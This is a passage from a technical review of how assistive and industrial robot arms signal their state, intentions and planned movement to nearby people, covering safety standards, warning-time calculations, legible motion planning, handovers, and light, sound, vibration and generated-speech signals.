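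IEC's *Amendment 1* (2024) strengthens the duty by requiring manufacturers to now consider any foreseeable loss or lack of situation awareness as a cause when they look for ways people might misuse the robot by mistake. The instructions must briefly describe how the robot physically works, partly to help operators develop that awareness. A manufacturer may also add a protective measure late in the project, such as telling the therapist to press a stop button. If the measure works only when the therapist understands the situation, the manufacturer must return to the design of the controls and displays and make sure that the therapist will understand it.

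In one worked example from an annex, an exoskeleton's motor overheats and stops abruptly, so the wearer may lose balance and fall. The wearer has to stop the machine, keep steady on crutches and call for help, while the therapist brings a chair. They can do this in time only if they know the motor is about to shut down. According to the annex, the exoskeleton therefore needs a signal of imminent shutdown that the operator can perceive and distinguish from others, and documents that explain what causes a shutdown.

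In another example, one therapist supervises several robots, any of which might bend a patient's joint too far or too fast. The therapist then has to stop that robot. If all the robots gave the same beep, the therapist would know that somebody was in danger but would have to look around the room to find out who.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), a draft revision, does not cover the feeding arm. It covers movement-related medical robots with any autonomy, but excludes devices that support daily activities without directly addressing the patient's movement functions. It lists feeding robots among these and refers their designers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. Electric wheelchairs also have their own standard. The designer of a feeding arm can still use the method in IEC's examples, which works equally well for a robot at a factory bench.

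### From a hazard to a message

The method starts with the hazards that remain after the designer has applied the physical safeguards. For each hazard, the designer writes down what the person must decide, by when, and what they need to know to decide correctly. The designer does this separately for everyone the machine could injure, because a worker at the bench, a colleague walking past and a technician clearing a jam face different decisions, as do the diner, the carer and the friends at the table.

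The deadline deserves particular care, because a correct message can arrive too late to help. The warning has to allow for each step between the signal and safety:

$$T_{warning} \ge t_{notice}+t_{decide}+t_{act}+t_{machine}$$

The first three terms are the times the person needs to notice the signal, work out what to do and do it. The last is the time the machine takes to carry out a command, which is zero if the person moves out of the way instead.

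Suppose the diner needs 0.5 s to notice a signal, 1 s to decide and 0.5 s to turn away. In those 2 s, a fork moving at 0.1 m/s covers 20 cm, so the signal must come before the fork is within 20 cm of the mouth. If the worker at the bench also needs 2 s, an arm moving at 1 m/s would cover 2 m, which is farther than most light arms can reach. A lamp that comes on as the arm starts moving would therefore be too late to warn the worker. The arm would have to signal before it moved, or move much more slowly.

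A diner who cannot turn away and has to press a switch with their cheek might need 3 s to act, and the arm perhaps 0.3 s to stop. The total rises to 4.8 s, during which the fork travels 48 cm. That could be the whole distance from plate to mouth, in which case no warning during the approach would come early enough. The designer should then have the arm wait at a safe distance until the diner signals that they are ready. These times are illustrative, and a designer would have to measure them with the people who will use the machine. If people cannot respond in time under any arrangement, the hazard needs a physical safeguard or a different task.

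The designer also has to check that a message would change what somebody does. One way to estimate its worth is

$$V=\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl[C(a_0,x)-C(a_x,x)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a possible state of the machine, $P(x)$ its probability, $a_0$ what the person would do without the message, $a_x$ what they would do after learning that the state is $x$, and $C$ the cost of that action in that state. If the person would act in the same way whatever the message said, $V$ is zero.

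Suppose the motionless bench arm has finished its job nine times out of ten and is only pausing the tenth time. A worker who waits loses 1 unit of time. A worker who reaches in loses nothing if the arm has finished, but suffers an injury counted as a loss of 1,000 units if it restarts. A cautious worker who knows these odds always waits, so a light that distinguishes the two states saves 0.9 units of time on average. A worker who assumes that a motionless arm has always finished would reach in every time, so the light prevents the injury and reduces the average loss by 99.9 units. The value of a message for safety therefore depends on what people would wrongly assume without it, and a designer who asks only well-trained colleagues may conclude that nobody needs the light.

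The last check is whether the person can already find out by looking. A diner who can see a piece of potato on the fork does not need the robot to announce it. Someone with poor sight might, which is another reason to go through the questions separately for each person.

### Kinds of content

People need a few types of information from the machine. One is its state and mode, which show whether it has finished, is pausing or has a fault, and what their next command will do. This information matters most when two states look alike. For example, an arm may stand still because it has finished or because a sensor has halted it.

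A machine can tell people what it will do next, where, and when. A worker about to receive a part from a robot arm often needs to know where more than what. They can guess that the arm is bringing the part, but may not know whether it will stop at their chest or their hands. When the arm releases the part, timing matters most.

Only the machine's belief about the person's goal lets the person correct a misunderstanding before it turns into movement. The feeding arm might assign a probability of 0.6 to potato when the diner wants carrot. If the arm shows which piece it has selected before reaching for it, the diner can object in time. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. It is worth showing if a low value would lead the person to check more carefully or take over.

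The machine's limits are the situations it cannot handle, such as a hand that no sensor covers. People usually need to learn these limits before they start, and sometimes long before. Another of IEC's examples is a robot that helps a patient move around outdoors and could leave the patient stranded if it runs out of power. The operator has to plan the trip before leaving the house so that the battery will last. An alarm when the battery is nearly empty would come far too late to help with that planning.

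Finally, the machine may need the person to do something, such as take the weight of a part or face the camera. A request can often replace an explanation. When the feeding arm stops short because its camera has lost the diner's face, "Please sit back" would more reliably keep the diner from leaning towards the fork than a report on the camera's state.

The machine can also give the reason for any of these, which is the "why" in the European Union's clause on planned actions. Reasons are useful when people should respond differently depending on the reason. If a bench arm has stopped because somebody is standing too close, the worker should step back, but if it has stopped because the gripper has failed, the worker should call a technician and keep their feet clear of the load.

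Researchers have studied some of the things a robot might tell people much more than others. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Gruenefeld and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how robots can show people where they are about to move. Besides motion, they found robots communicating their state, giving instructions and attracting attention so that people would notice the other messages. They also classified the information by whether it concerned space or time. Their main categories do not include the robot's belief about the person's goal, its confidence or its limits, probably in part because they searched for work on motion. The review is a useful history of what researchers had tried by the early 2020s, but it does not establish which designs prevent injuries.

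### How much is too much

Every message takes some attention, which the formula for $V$ leaves out. The best-known experiments on how extra messages affect people found a more complicated pattern than each item adding to the person's workload until they start to miss things.

They began with a model by Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues. It divides what a software agent can reveal into three levels that correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first covers the agent's current goal and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcome it predicts and how uncertain it is. Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty people directed a team of simulated unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent proposed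 a preferred plan and a back-up. The preferred plan was not always the better one, so participants had to decide when to reject it.

Participants made better choices when the display included the agent's reasoning, and did best when it also showed uncertainty. They did not take longer to respond, and their workload was no higher, whether measured by questionnaire or by physical signs such as eye movements. The extra information was directly relevant to their choice, which may explain why it did not feel like a burden.

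Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* that explaining an agent's reasoning helped people only up to a point. Participants guided a simulated convoy while watching for threats and answering messages from their commanders. An agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw none. With still more detail, performance fell and people went back to accepting bad suggestions. In this study, too much explanation led people to trust the agent when they should not have, which is more dangerous than responding slowly.

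The two results are compatible, since the convoy task gave people more to do at once, which may have made the additional detail harder to use. Together they suggest that the number of items on a display is a poor guide to the burden on the person, and that an item helps when it bears directly on the decision the person is making. But both experiments used military simulations on a screen, and neither involved a robot moving a fork in front of the participant's face. A diner in conversation probably has less attention to spare than a participant whose only job is to compare two plans, so a designer should treat even the encouraging result with caution.

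### The two machines

The following table applies the method to the bench arm and the feeding arm.

| Moment | What the person decides | By when | What they need to know | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench arm brings a part | Whether to lean in | Before the arm sets off | That it is about to move, and where the part will stop | Next action, place |
| Gripper is about to open | When to take the weight | Before the release | That the arm will let go once they hold the part firmly | Time, request |
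| Bench arm stands still | Whether to reach in | Before a hand enters | Whether the arm has finished or could restart | State |
| Feeding arm selects food | Whether to object | Before the fork picks it up | Which piece the arm has selected | Belief |
| Fork is ready to approach | Whether to eat now or talk | At least 2 s before it arrives | That the fork is about to come forward | Next action, time |
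| Fork stops short | Whether to lean forward | As soon as it stops | That the arm may start again, and that they should sit back | State, request |
| Diner might cough | Whether to rely on the arm to withdraw | Before the meal | Whether the arm can detect a cough | Limits |

A single status light would not be enough for either machine, because green for "working normally" would be accurate in most of the rows but would help with none of the decisions. The last row involves no signal during the meal because a coughing diner has no time to read one. If the arm cannot detect a cough, the diner and the carer need to know this before the meal, and the designer should look again for a physical way to make the fork safe.

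The table leaves out the probability that the feeding arm assigns to its guess, which the software could easily display next to the selected piece, such as 60% for potato. Whether the number is 60% or 90%, a diner who wants potato will let the arm continue, and one who wants carrot will object. Displaying the number therefore has zero value in the formula, and reading it takes the diner's eyes off the fork. The software does need the number, because when potato and carrot come out almost equal, the arm should ask which one the diner wants. The diner can answer without seeing the percentage.

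## Movement that shows where the robot is going

A feeding arm has to move towards the plate anyway, so a designer can choose a path that shows the diner early which piece of food the arm has selected. This needs no lamp or loudspeaker, and the diner is probably already watching the fork. But it works only if people interpret the path correctly, which they often but not always do in experiments.

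### Legible and predictable movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that earlier work tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

Suppose a piece of potato and a piece of carrot lie side by side on the plate, with the carrot on the right. A diner who has just asked for carrot would expect the fork to go straight to it. But for most of the way, a straight path to the carrot looks much like a straight path to the potato. Swinging the fork out to the right at the start makes it clear sooner that it isn't going to the potato, but looks slightly odd to anyone who already knows where it is going.

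The better path therefore depends on whether the person already knows the robot's goal. At a bench where the arm fetches the same part all day, the worker knows the goal and benefits from the path they expect. If the software selects among several parts, the worker has to infer the goal and benefits from a legible path, which makes it clear early which part the arm is reaching for. When the parts are far apart, the direct path is both expected and legible.

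### How an observer infers the goal

The mathematical model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If the movement so far would be a wasteful way to reach a goal, the observer considers that goal less likely. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, used this idea to plan paths automatically. For each possible goal $G$, the planner works out how much extra cost the movement so far would imply:

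$$\Delta_G = C[\xi_{S\to Q}] + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)$$

Here $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$ is the cost of the path from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and $V_G$ is the cost of the cheapest path from a given point to the goal. The observer's probability for the goal is then

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{P(G)\,e^{-\Delta_G}}{\sum_{G'}P(G')\,e^{-\Delta_{G'}}}$$

where $P(G)$ is the probability the observer gave it before the arm moved.

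In this example, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and there are two possible goals, A at (10, 1) and B at (10, −1). The cost is the length of the path, and the observer at first considers both goals equally likely. The table compares a hand halfway along the direct line to A with one that has swung out one unit farther.

| Position halfway | Extra cost if the goal is A | Extra cost if the goal is B | Probability of A |
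|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5), on the direct line | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| (5, 1.5), swung outwards | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The swing lengthens the path to both goals, but it adds more to the path to B. The full path to A through (5, 1.5) is 10.25 units long, against 10.05 for the direct line, so the robot travels only about 2% farther.

To compare whole paths, the planner averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the duration $T$ of the movement and gives more weight to the early part:

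$$L(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

A simple weight is $f(t)=T-t$, which falls steadily to zero. With this weight, if the hand moves forward at a constant rate, the direct path scores about 0.54 and the outward one about 0.58. The planner searches for the path with the highest score, so it produces exaggerated movement without being programmed to, because exaggeration makes the goals easier to tell apart early on.

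These numbers depend on the units of cost, and so on how strongly the observer responds to a small detour. They do not predict what share of real people would guess correctly. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by dividing the cost by a parameter $\lambda$ that represents inattention. Doubling $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 in the example lowers the two probabilities to 0.52 and 0.57. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, both approach 0.5, which represents an observer who learns nothing from the path, such as someone looking at a phone.

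### Experiments with watchers and partners

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people. Videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the direct and exaggerated paths matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

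On average, people rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the exaggerated path on a seven-point scale. The exaggerated path scored higher on a measure combining speed and correctness, with 6.75 against 5.73, and random guessing would score about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the answers.

The direct path was no more predictable than the exaggerated one when HERB performed them. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This variation is a problem because the model requires a measure of what an observer considers efficient. People may find a wheelchair-mounted arm even harder to predict, because its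 joints do not resemble a human shoulder and elbow.

Working next to a robot is harder than watching one on video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Every participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" movement. Functional movement only has to reach the goal without a collision. The main measurements came from an order in which the cups stood close together.

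With legible movement, participants identified the right cup 33% sooner than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. There was no difference when the cups were far apart. The total time for the task did not fall significantly, partly because some people who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to make sure. Functional movement was clearly worst, but the researchers had generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so the result may overstate how bad such movement usually is.

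Participants rated their safety and comfort about the same with legible and predictable movement, and lower with functional movement. Some found the functional movement deceptive, yet most still worked alongside the arm during it without waiting for it to stop. Their main complaint was that they could not coordinate with it. The researchers suggest that being in a laboratory may have led people to overtrust the robot. Whatever the reason, designers cannot count on people to keep away from an arm just because they find it confusing.

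Participants also rated the legible movement as at least as predictable as the direct movement. Of 16 other people who watched videos online and did not have to infer anything, about 70% said the direct path was closer to what they had expected. People who had worked with the robot seem to have decided afterwards that the helpful movement was natural. An assessor who asks workers whether a robot moved as expected may therefore be measuring how easy the job was.

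### Handovers

People use small cues from their eyes, arms and fingers to agree on where and when to hand something over. Researchers have tried giving robots similar cues.

In 2014 AJung Moon and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had a robot hand water bottles to 102 people. When it turned its head towards the place where it would offer the bottle, people reached for the bottle earlier than when it gave no such cue. Most bench arms have no head, and adding one could mislead workers. If the cameras that track workers' hands are on the ceiling, the head may turn towards a worker whose hands the cameras can't see.

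A robot's arm posture helps people tell whether it is offering an object or just carrying it. Maya Cakmak and colleagues found in 2011 that people were slow to take objects from the robot HERB when they did not realise it was offering them. Others grabbed too early because nothing showed when the robot was ready. A clear change of posture, from holding the object close to extending it, eliminated the early attempts. At a workbench, a worker who reaches too early may pull on a part while the gripper still holds it, or put their fingers between the part and the arm.

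The receiver can tell mainly by touch when the giver is letting go. In 2012, Wesley Chan and colleagues measured the forces as 18 people, working in pairs, passed weighted objects to each other. The giver loosened their grip as the receiver took more of the load. The giver seemed to be responsible for not dropping the object, and the receiver for keeping the transfer efficient. A robot can do the same as the giver if its gripper measures the load and loosens in proportion as the receiver takes it. The receiver then feels the object coming free and can hold on more tightly. However, a load sensor alone cannot distinguish a firm grasp from an elbow pushing up on the object, so the robot needs another check before it opens the gripper completely.

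Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, studied how a robotic arm's approach affects the person taking an object from it. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and used a hand-held tool to take a small peg from a simulated arm. In the first experiment, 24 people started earlier and reached more directly when the arm moved first than when it waited for them to begin. They did nearly as well when the arm waited but then mirrored their movement, so letting the person influence where the handover happens may partly make up for the lack of an early cue.

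A second experiment varied how the arm's speed changed during the movement. People brought the tool closer to the peg when the arm slowed gently before the handover, and missed the peg more often when the arm kept accelerating until it arrived. A third experiment varied when the arm turned the peg to its final angle. People took longer to reach the peg and succeeded less often when the arm turned it only in the second half of the movement, rather than beforehand or throughout. The receiver needs to know the angle early because it determines how to hold the hand.

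The designer of a bench arm can use these results to make some simple improvements, such as turning the part before bringing it over and braking gradually. The results have little to do with release, since the virtual peg had no weight and snapped onto the tool. Keenan and Dessing describe the work as exploratory, and nobody yet knows how well it carries over to physical arms.

### Planners with an adjustable setting

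Early planners looked for the most legible path, which often exaggerates the robot's movement more than the situation requires. If only one piece of food is left, for example, the robot's target is already obvious, so a wide swing only delays the meal.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let the designer choose how clearly a robot's motion shows its goal. They generated many curved paths to each goal and scored every point $x$ on a path by $\phi(x\mid g^*)=-\log P(g^*\mid x)$, where $g^*$ is the true goal. In this version, the observer judges only by how close the hand is to each goal, ignoring its speed and the route it took. They gave more weight to scores near the start of the path, then ranked the results and spread them over a scale from −1, for the most ambiguous path, to 1, for the most legible, with predictable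 movement in the middle.

The planner is a diffusion model, a type of generative software that starts from random noise and refines it step by step, here into a path with the chosen level of legibility. A second diffusion model turns the path into commands for the arm. In a simulated task with two blocks, the planner at its highest setting scored 1.96 on a distance-based measure of legibility, compared with 1.97 for an earlier diffusion planner that always aimed for the most legible path and 1.54 for an ordinary one. Lower settings gave progressively less legible paths, and the arm reached the right block every time.

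An adjustable level would suit a feeding arm, which could exaggerate its movement when the potato touches the carrot and go straight when the pieces are far apart. Shi and colleagues suggest the ambiguous end of the scale for contests with an adversary, but it has no obvious use beside a patient. However, they tested no human participants, and their distance-based measure simply gives higher scores to paths that stay far from the wrong block, so a swing that baffled everyone watching could score very well. The scale also comes from ranking the generated paths, so a setting of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on another table. Before relying on any setting, designers would need to measure how soon the intended users recognise the goal.

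Other recent work uses the same mathematics to show what a robot has inferred about its user. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for instance, tested a robot arm with 15 people, who each steered it towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart.

### Where legible movement fails

Exaggerated movement can look like a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa limited the cost of the path, $C[\xi]\le\beta$, and raised the limit in steps from the direct path up to $\beta=320$. They showed videos of a moving dot to 297 people. Recognition of the goal improved until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the $\beta=320$ path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the $\beta=40$ path, and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model cannot predict this reaction because it only allows the observer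 to choose among the listed goals.

A carer who sees a feeding arm swing wide may press the stop button unnecessarily. Once used to wide swings, the carer may also fail to react when a fault causes a strange path. Moderate, consistent exaggeration of the movement reduces both problems, though nobody has tested the second in these studies.

A goal missing from the robot's list can reverse the effect of exaggeration. Suppose that in the example above the diner can also see a piece of bread at (10, 3), which the software has not detected. When the robot reaches (5, 1.5), it is exactly on the straight line from the start to the bread. If all three goals were equally likely at the start, the observer now assigns a probability of 0.44 to the bread and only 0.36 to A. On the direct path, A would still have been the most likely goal, at 0.38. The robot's planner, which includes only two goals, would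 calculate 0.64 for A and wrongly count the exaggeration as a success.

Even a complete list of possible goals does not always help the robot show where it is going. If the true goal lies between two others, a swing to either side suggests the wrong one, so no path is more legible than the straight one. Someone eating from a crowded plate with the robot's help would then need another cue, such as a light or a spoken word.

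The same movement also looks different from different places. In the two-goal example, someone directly behind the start sees the hand swing to one side. Someone off to the side, in line with the two goals, sees one goal behind the other. The hand's outward swing is then towards or away from them, which is hard to judge, so it tells them little. Goyal and colleagues mention earlier planners that keep expressive movement within a person's field of view. That helps when one person matters most, as the diner usually does when the arm selects food. A carer across the table might still misread the same path. If both people have to act on the movement, the designer should check the path from both seats and may find that no single path works well.

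In a cramped space, showing which side a robot will pass on can be more useful than showing its destination. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, in which 45 people repeatedly walked towards a wheeled robot. One version of the robot made its destination clear, others showed which side they would pass on, and a plain version did neither. People rated the destination version lowest for competence, with an average of 4.62 on a nine-point scale. The plain version averaged 5.05, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Versions that adapted the passing side to the walker scored 5.66 and 5.75. People also changed speed more abruptly around the destination version than around any version that showed a passing side.

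The destination was obvious because the robot could only be going to the other end of the hallway. Movement that emphasised this destination kept the robot near the middle of the hallway, and some participants complained that it ignored where they were. People coming towards a smart wheelchair in a hospital corridor similarly need to know whether to keep left or right. In a second study with another 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this. The participants in the first study were mostly young adults at a university, and the robot travelled at only 0.33 m/s, so the results may not apply to frail patients or faster wheelchairs.

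A fast arm may also finish moving before anyone can use the information its movement gives. If one unit in the two-goal example is 10 cm, the path is about a metre long, and an arm moving at 0.7 m/s covers it in roughly 1.4 s. The worker in the earlier warning calculation needed 2 s to respond. Legible movement might help that worker fetch the right tool a little sooner, but it would be too late to serve as a warning. A fork that takes nearly 5 s to travel from plate to mouth leaves much more time to respond.

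A legible path may also bring the arm closer to somebody. If the worker rests a hand at (5, 2.5) on the same scale, the direct path passes about 20 cm from it and the outward path 10 cm. The planner's score contains no term for injury. Dragan and Srinivasa account for obstacles through an observer's expectation that the robot will avoid them, and in cluttered scenes their planner may move the robot closer to an obstacle to make the goal clearer. That may be acceptable near a box, but not near a person's hand or face.

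The designer should first set the separation distances and the speed and force limits, then let the planner search for a legible path only within those limits. Near a diner's face, the arm may have no room to swing, and it should then approach in the same straight line every time.

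## Lights, projections, sound, speech and vibration

When a robot arm approaches every bite along the same straight line, the diner cannot tell from its path when it will set off. A lamp, a tone, a spoken sentence or a vibrating pad can signal the start. When people are waiting for a signal, their reaction times to light, sound and touch usually differ by only a few hundredths of a second. The channels differ much more in how likely people are to notice the signal and how long they need to understand it.

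### Lights

A lamp is cheap and silent, and a worker can check it at any moment. It works best for showing a few robot states that people already associate with a colour. Flashing makes a lamp easier to notice but slower to read. If it flashes once a second, someone who glances at it may see it only lit or only dark. People can miss the signal when they look away, when something blocks their view, or when sunlight washes it out. Many men have trouble distinguishing red from green, so the signals for two states should differ in position or rhythm as well as colour.

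*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate with people. In one version, a strip of lights on the base pulsed white to ask for attention, swept yellow to announce a left turn, and pulsed red for an error. In the other, a small humanoid robot called NAO rode on the base and used gestures, head movements and speech, for example pointing left while saying "Turning left." The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online. Another 139 people watched the real robot in a Munich science museum, where an experimenter triggered each signal by remote control. After each signal, participants chose its meaning from a list of six.

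| Message | Correct with lights | Correct with speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Left turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

About 23% of people misread the red light, against 9% for the richer signal. This statistically significant difference contradicts the paper's conclusion that lights are "equally effective" for simple, safety-critical states such as errors. Red was still by far the clearest of the three lights, probably because people know it from traffic signals and household appliances. The turn signal imitated a car's indicator and seems to have lost its meaning away from the road. Direction is also awkward to show with a moving light, because a light that sweeps towards the robot's left moves to the right for someone facing it.

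The strip pulsed red at the same rate for an internal fault and for a blocked path, so people could not tell from the light whether to call a technician or clear the way. In the blocked-path test, 77% of people who saw the light interpreted it as an error, compared with 54% for NAO with speech and 28% for NAO's gestures alone. The light's higher figure may not mean it communicated better, because the list of answers had no option for a blocked path. Someone who heard the robot ask for help could reasonably have chosen "tried to get attention".

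Participants gave correct answers 65% of the time on average online and 35% in the museum, with the largest drop for lights. Different people took part in each setting, which may explain some of the drop. However, the researchers had screened off part of the museum to reduce distractions, and a factory or hospital ward would normally be busier. A designer who tests a signal only on video will probably overestimate how well it works.

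### Projection and headsets

A projector can outline the place on the bench where a part will stop, so the worker does not have to work out where "30 centimetres to your left" is. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that objects or the worker's own body can block the beam, so the worker may misread the picture. A partly hidden outline can be worse than none, because it makes the area the arm will enter look smaller than it is. A flat outline also does not show how high above the table the arm will pass.

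An augmented-reality headset can draw the arm's future path in three dimensions, but the wearer sees it only while facing it, and the device covers part of their view. Passing colleagues without a headset can't see the path at all. In a comparison by A. Hietanen on a realistic manufacturing task, cited by Grushko and colleagues, people felt less safe with a headset than with a projector. A monitor puts no weight on the head, but the worker has to interrupt the task to look at it.

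### Sound and speech

People can hear a tone wherever they are looking, so it is a good warning that something is about to start. It conveys little else, and in a room with several machines, people may not know which one made it. Noise, ear protection or hearing loss can stop people from hearing it. People also learn to ignore a tone that sounds before every harmless movement.

Words can name a specific action, and anyone who knows the language can understand them without training. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in situations such as turning or meeting a pedestrian. Each person watched ten clips and predicted what the robot would do next. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, roughly the same as guessing among the six answers. Accuracy was 44% when the robot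 leaned or gestured, 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with the same phrases on a display.

The advantage of words is probably smaller in practice. The phrase "TURNING LEFT" almost repeated one of the possible answers, and the researchers had enlarged the display to make it readable. Outside a video, a person may be too far away to read the text or too busy to listen. The confidence ratings are more worrying for safety, because people who saw no signal rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 even though most of their predictions were wrong. Designers therefore cannot rely on people to notice that they need more information.

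Speech is also slow. At 150 words a minute, "Turning left" takes less than a second, but a 36-word sentence takes more than 14 seconds. A feeding arm that announced every bite at a restaurant would keep interrupting the diner's conversation.

### Vibration

Vibration reaches people who are looking elsewhere in a noisy room, and nobody else has to notice it. In an early demonstration, Grushko and colleagues fitted six small motors to each of a pair of work gloves. A single overhead camera tracked the gloves, and software calculated the distance $d$ from each hand to the nearest point that any part of the robot arm would occupy during the rest of its planned movement. Within a reaction distance $d_r$ of 15 cm, the motors vibrated with intensity

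$$v_d=(v_{max}-v_{min})\,\frac{d_r-d}{d_r}+v_{min}$$

where $v_{min}$ is 60% and $v_{max}$ is 80% of the motor's full drive signal. For a hand 5 cm from the future path, the intensity is $20\times 10/15+60$, or about 73%. The scale starts at 60% because most users noticed nothing below 50%, so only 20 percentage points remain to express the whole range of distances. A pulse of 95% lasting 0.3 s meant that the arm had changed its path. A continuous 85% on both gloves meant that it could find no path, which is only slightly stronger than the maximum for distance.

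Sixteen members of a university, five of them with no background in robotics, tested the gloves with a UR3e, a small tabletop arm. The arm moved towards one of five numbered positions at no more than 8 cm/s, and participants had to name the position before the arm reached it, without getting in the arm's way. The researchers told participants to watch their hands, not the robot, when wearing the gloves. With the gloves, the average time fell by over 45%, from 11.28 to 6.15 seconds, and all 16 people preferred them.

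That result covers only correct answers, because the researchers discarded the times of failed attempts. The success rate was lower with the gloves, so participants may have been faster partly because they guessed more hastily. All the motors in a glove vibrated equally, giving no sense of direction, and some participants confused positions 1 and 2. Participants also had to move their hands close to the robot arm's future path to feel where it was, whereas someone working at a bench should move away from it.

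The study did not measure injuries or near misses. It counted an attempt as a failure if the participant gave a wrong answer, blocked the arm's path or touched the arm, and the paper does not separate the wrong answers from the other failures. The study therefore provides no evidence that the gloves prevent collisions.

The gloves could also fail to warn a worker whose hand was moving fast, because the software updated their position in its model only 7 to 10 times a second. At 2.0 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes for a reaching hand, the hand moves at least 20 cm between updates and could cross the 15 cm zone before the motors react. The robot's collision avoidance used the same model, so it needs a separate physical safeguard as a backup. An electric screwdriver can also mask the vibration, and a glove with a flat battery gives no warning. Someone with a spinal cord injury who has no feeling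 in their hands needs the motor placed where they can feel it, such as on the shoulder or neck.

### Speech made from a planned movement

Fixed phrases such as "Turning left" are enough for a robot with few actions, but an arm that washes, shaves and feeds people would need many more. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) presents software that writes these phrases automatically from a camera image and the planned path of the robot's hand.

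CoRI first finds the person's joints and facial features in the image and blurs the face for privacy. It divides the arm's path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each segment over the image, using colours to show speed and force. The software is not given the task, so a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, describes each segment and infers its purpose. A language model then turns each description into one sentence for the user.

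Sixteen people tried CoRI in three tasks with two robots. Stretch 3, a mobile robot, wiped their forearm with a dry cloth and moved a clipper with a harmless plastic head over it. An xArm 7, mounted on a table, brought them food on a spoon. Each person completed 18 trials, some with CoRI's sentences, some without speech, and some with a scripted line consisting only of "I'm moving towards your" and the nearest body part. Participants rated CoRI significantly higher than the script on all six questions, including how well they understood what the robot was going to do and how clearly it told them what to do. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not check whether people predicted the movements correctly or reacted safely.

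Wang and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was to follow from a full description of the plan. CoRI averaged 0.95 in all three tasks. The script scored 0.88 for bathing, 0.70 for shaving and 0.69 for feeding.

CoRI handles only movements planned in advance, partly because querying the models causes a delay, for which the paper gives no figure. An arm that adjusts its path whenever the diner's head moves could already have abandoned a path by the time the sentence describing it is ready.

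The robot's spoken sentences can also come too late, even when the software prepares them in advance. The robot speaks the first sentence before it starts to move, and starts each later one early enough for half of it to play before the movement it describes. In one bathing trial, the second sentence was 36 words long and ended with "please continue to hold your arm steady". At 150 words a minute, that request would begin more than four seconds after the cloth had started along the person's arm. A safety request should come first in the sentence, and the robot should finish the sentence before it moves.

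In the same trial, the third sentence given to the participant described the robot as moving "back to your left wrist", but the planned movement ended 16.3 cm from the wrist. The software had given the vision-language model the distance and identified the wrist as the closest body part. The model reduced this to "near the left wrist", and by the final sentence the wrist had become the destination. The error was harmless here because the arm was moving away, but the sentence was clear and the participant had no reason to doubt it.

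### When the robot does something else

CoRI starts with a movement and describes it. Many newer robots work in the opposite order, using a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and an instruction, writes a plan in words and then generates motor commands. The commands may not carry out the plan, so reading it aloud could mislead the user about what the robot will do.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, tested such models in simulated household tasks. On familiar tasks the written plans were always right, and most failures happened because the movement did not follow the plan. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would grasp the cream cheese, so a person who had heard the plan would be watching the wrong object.

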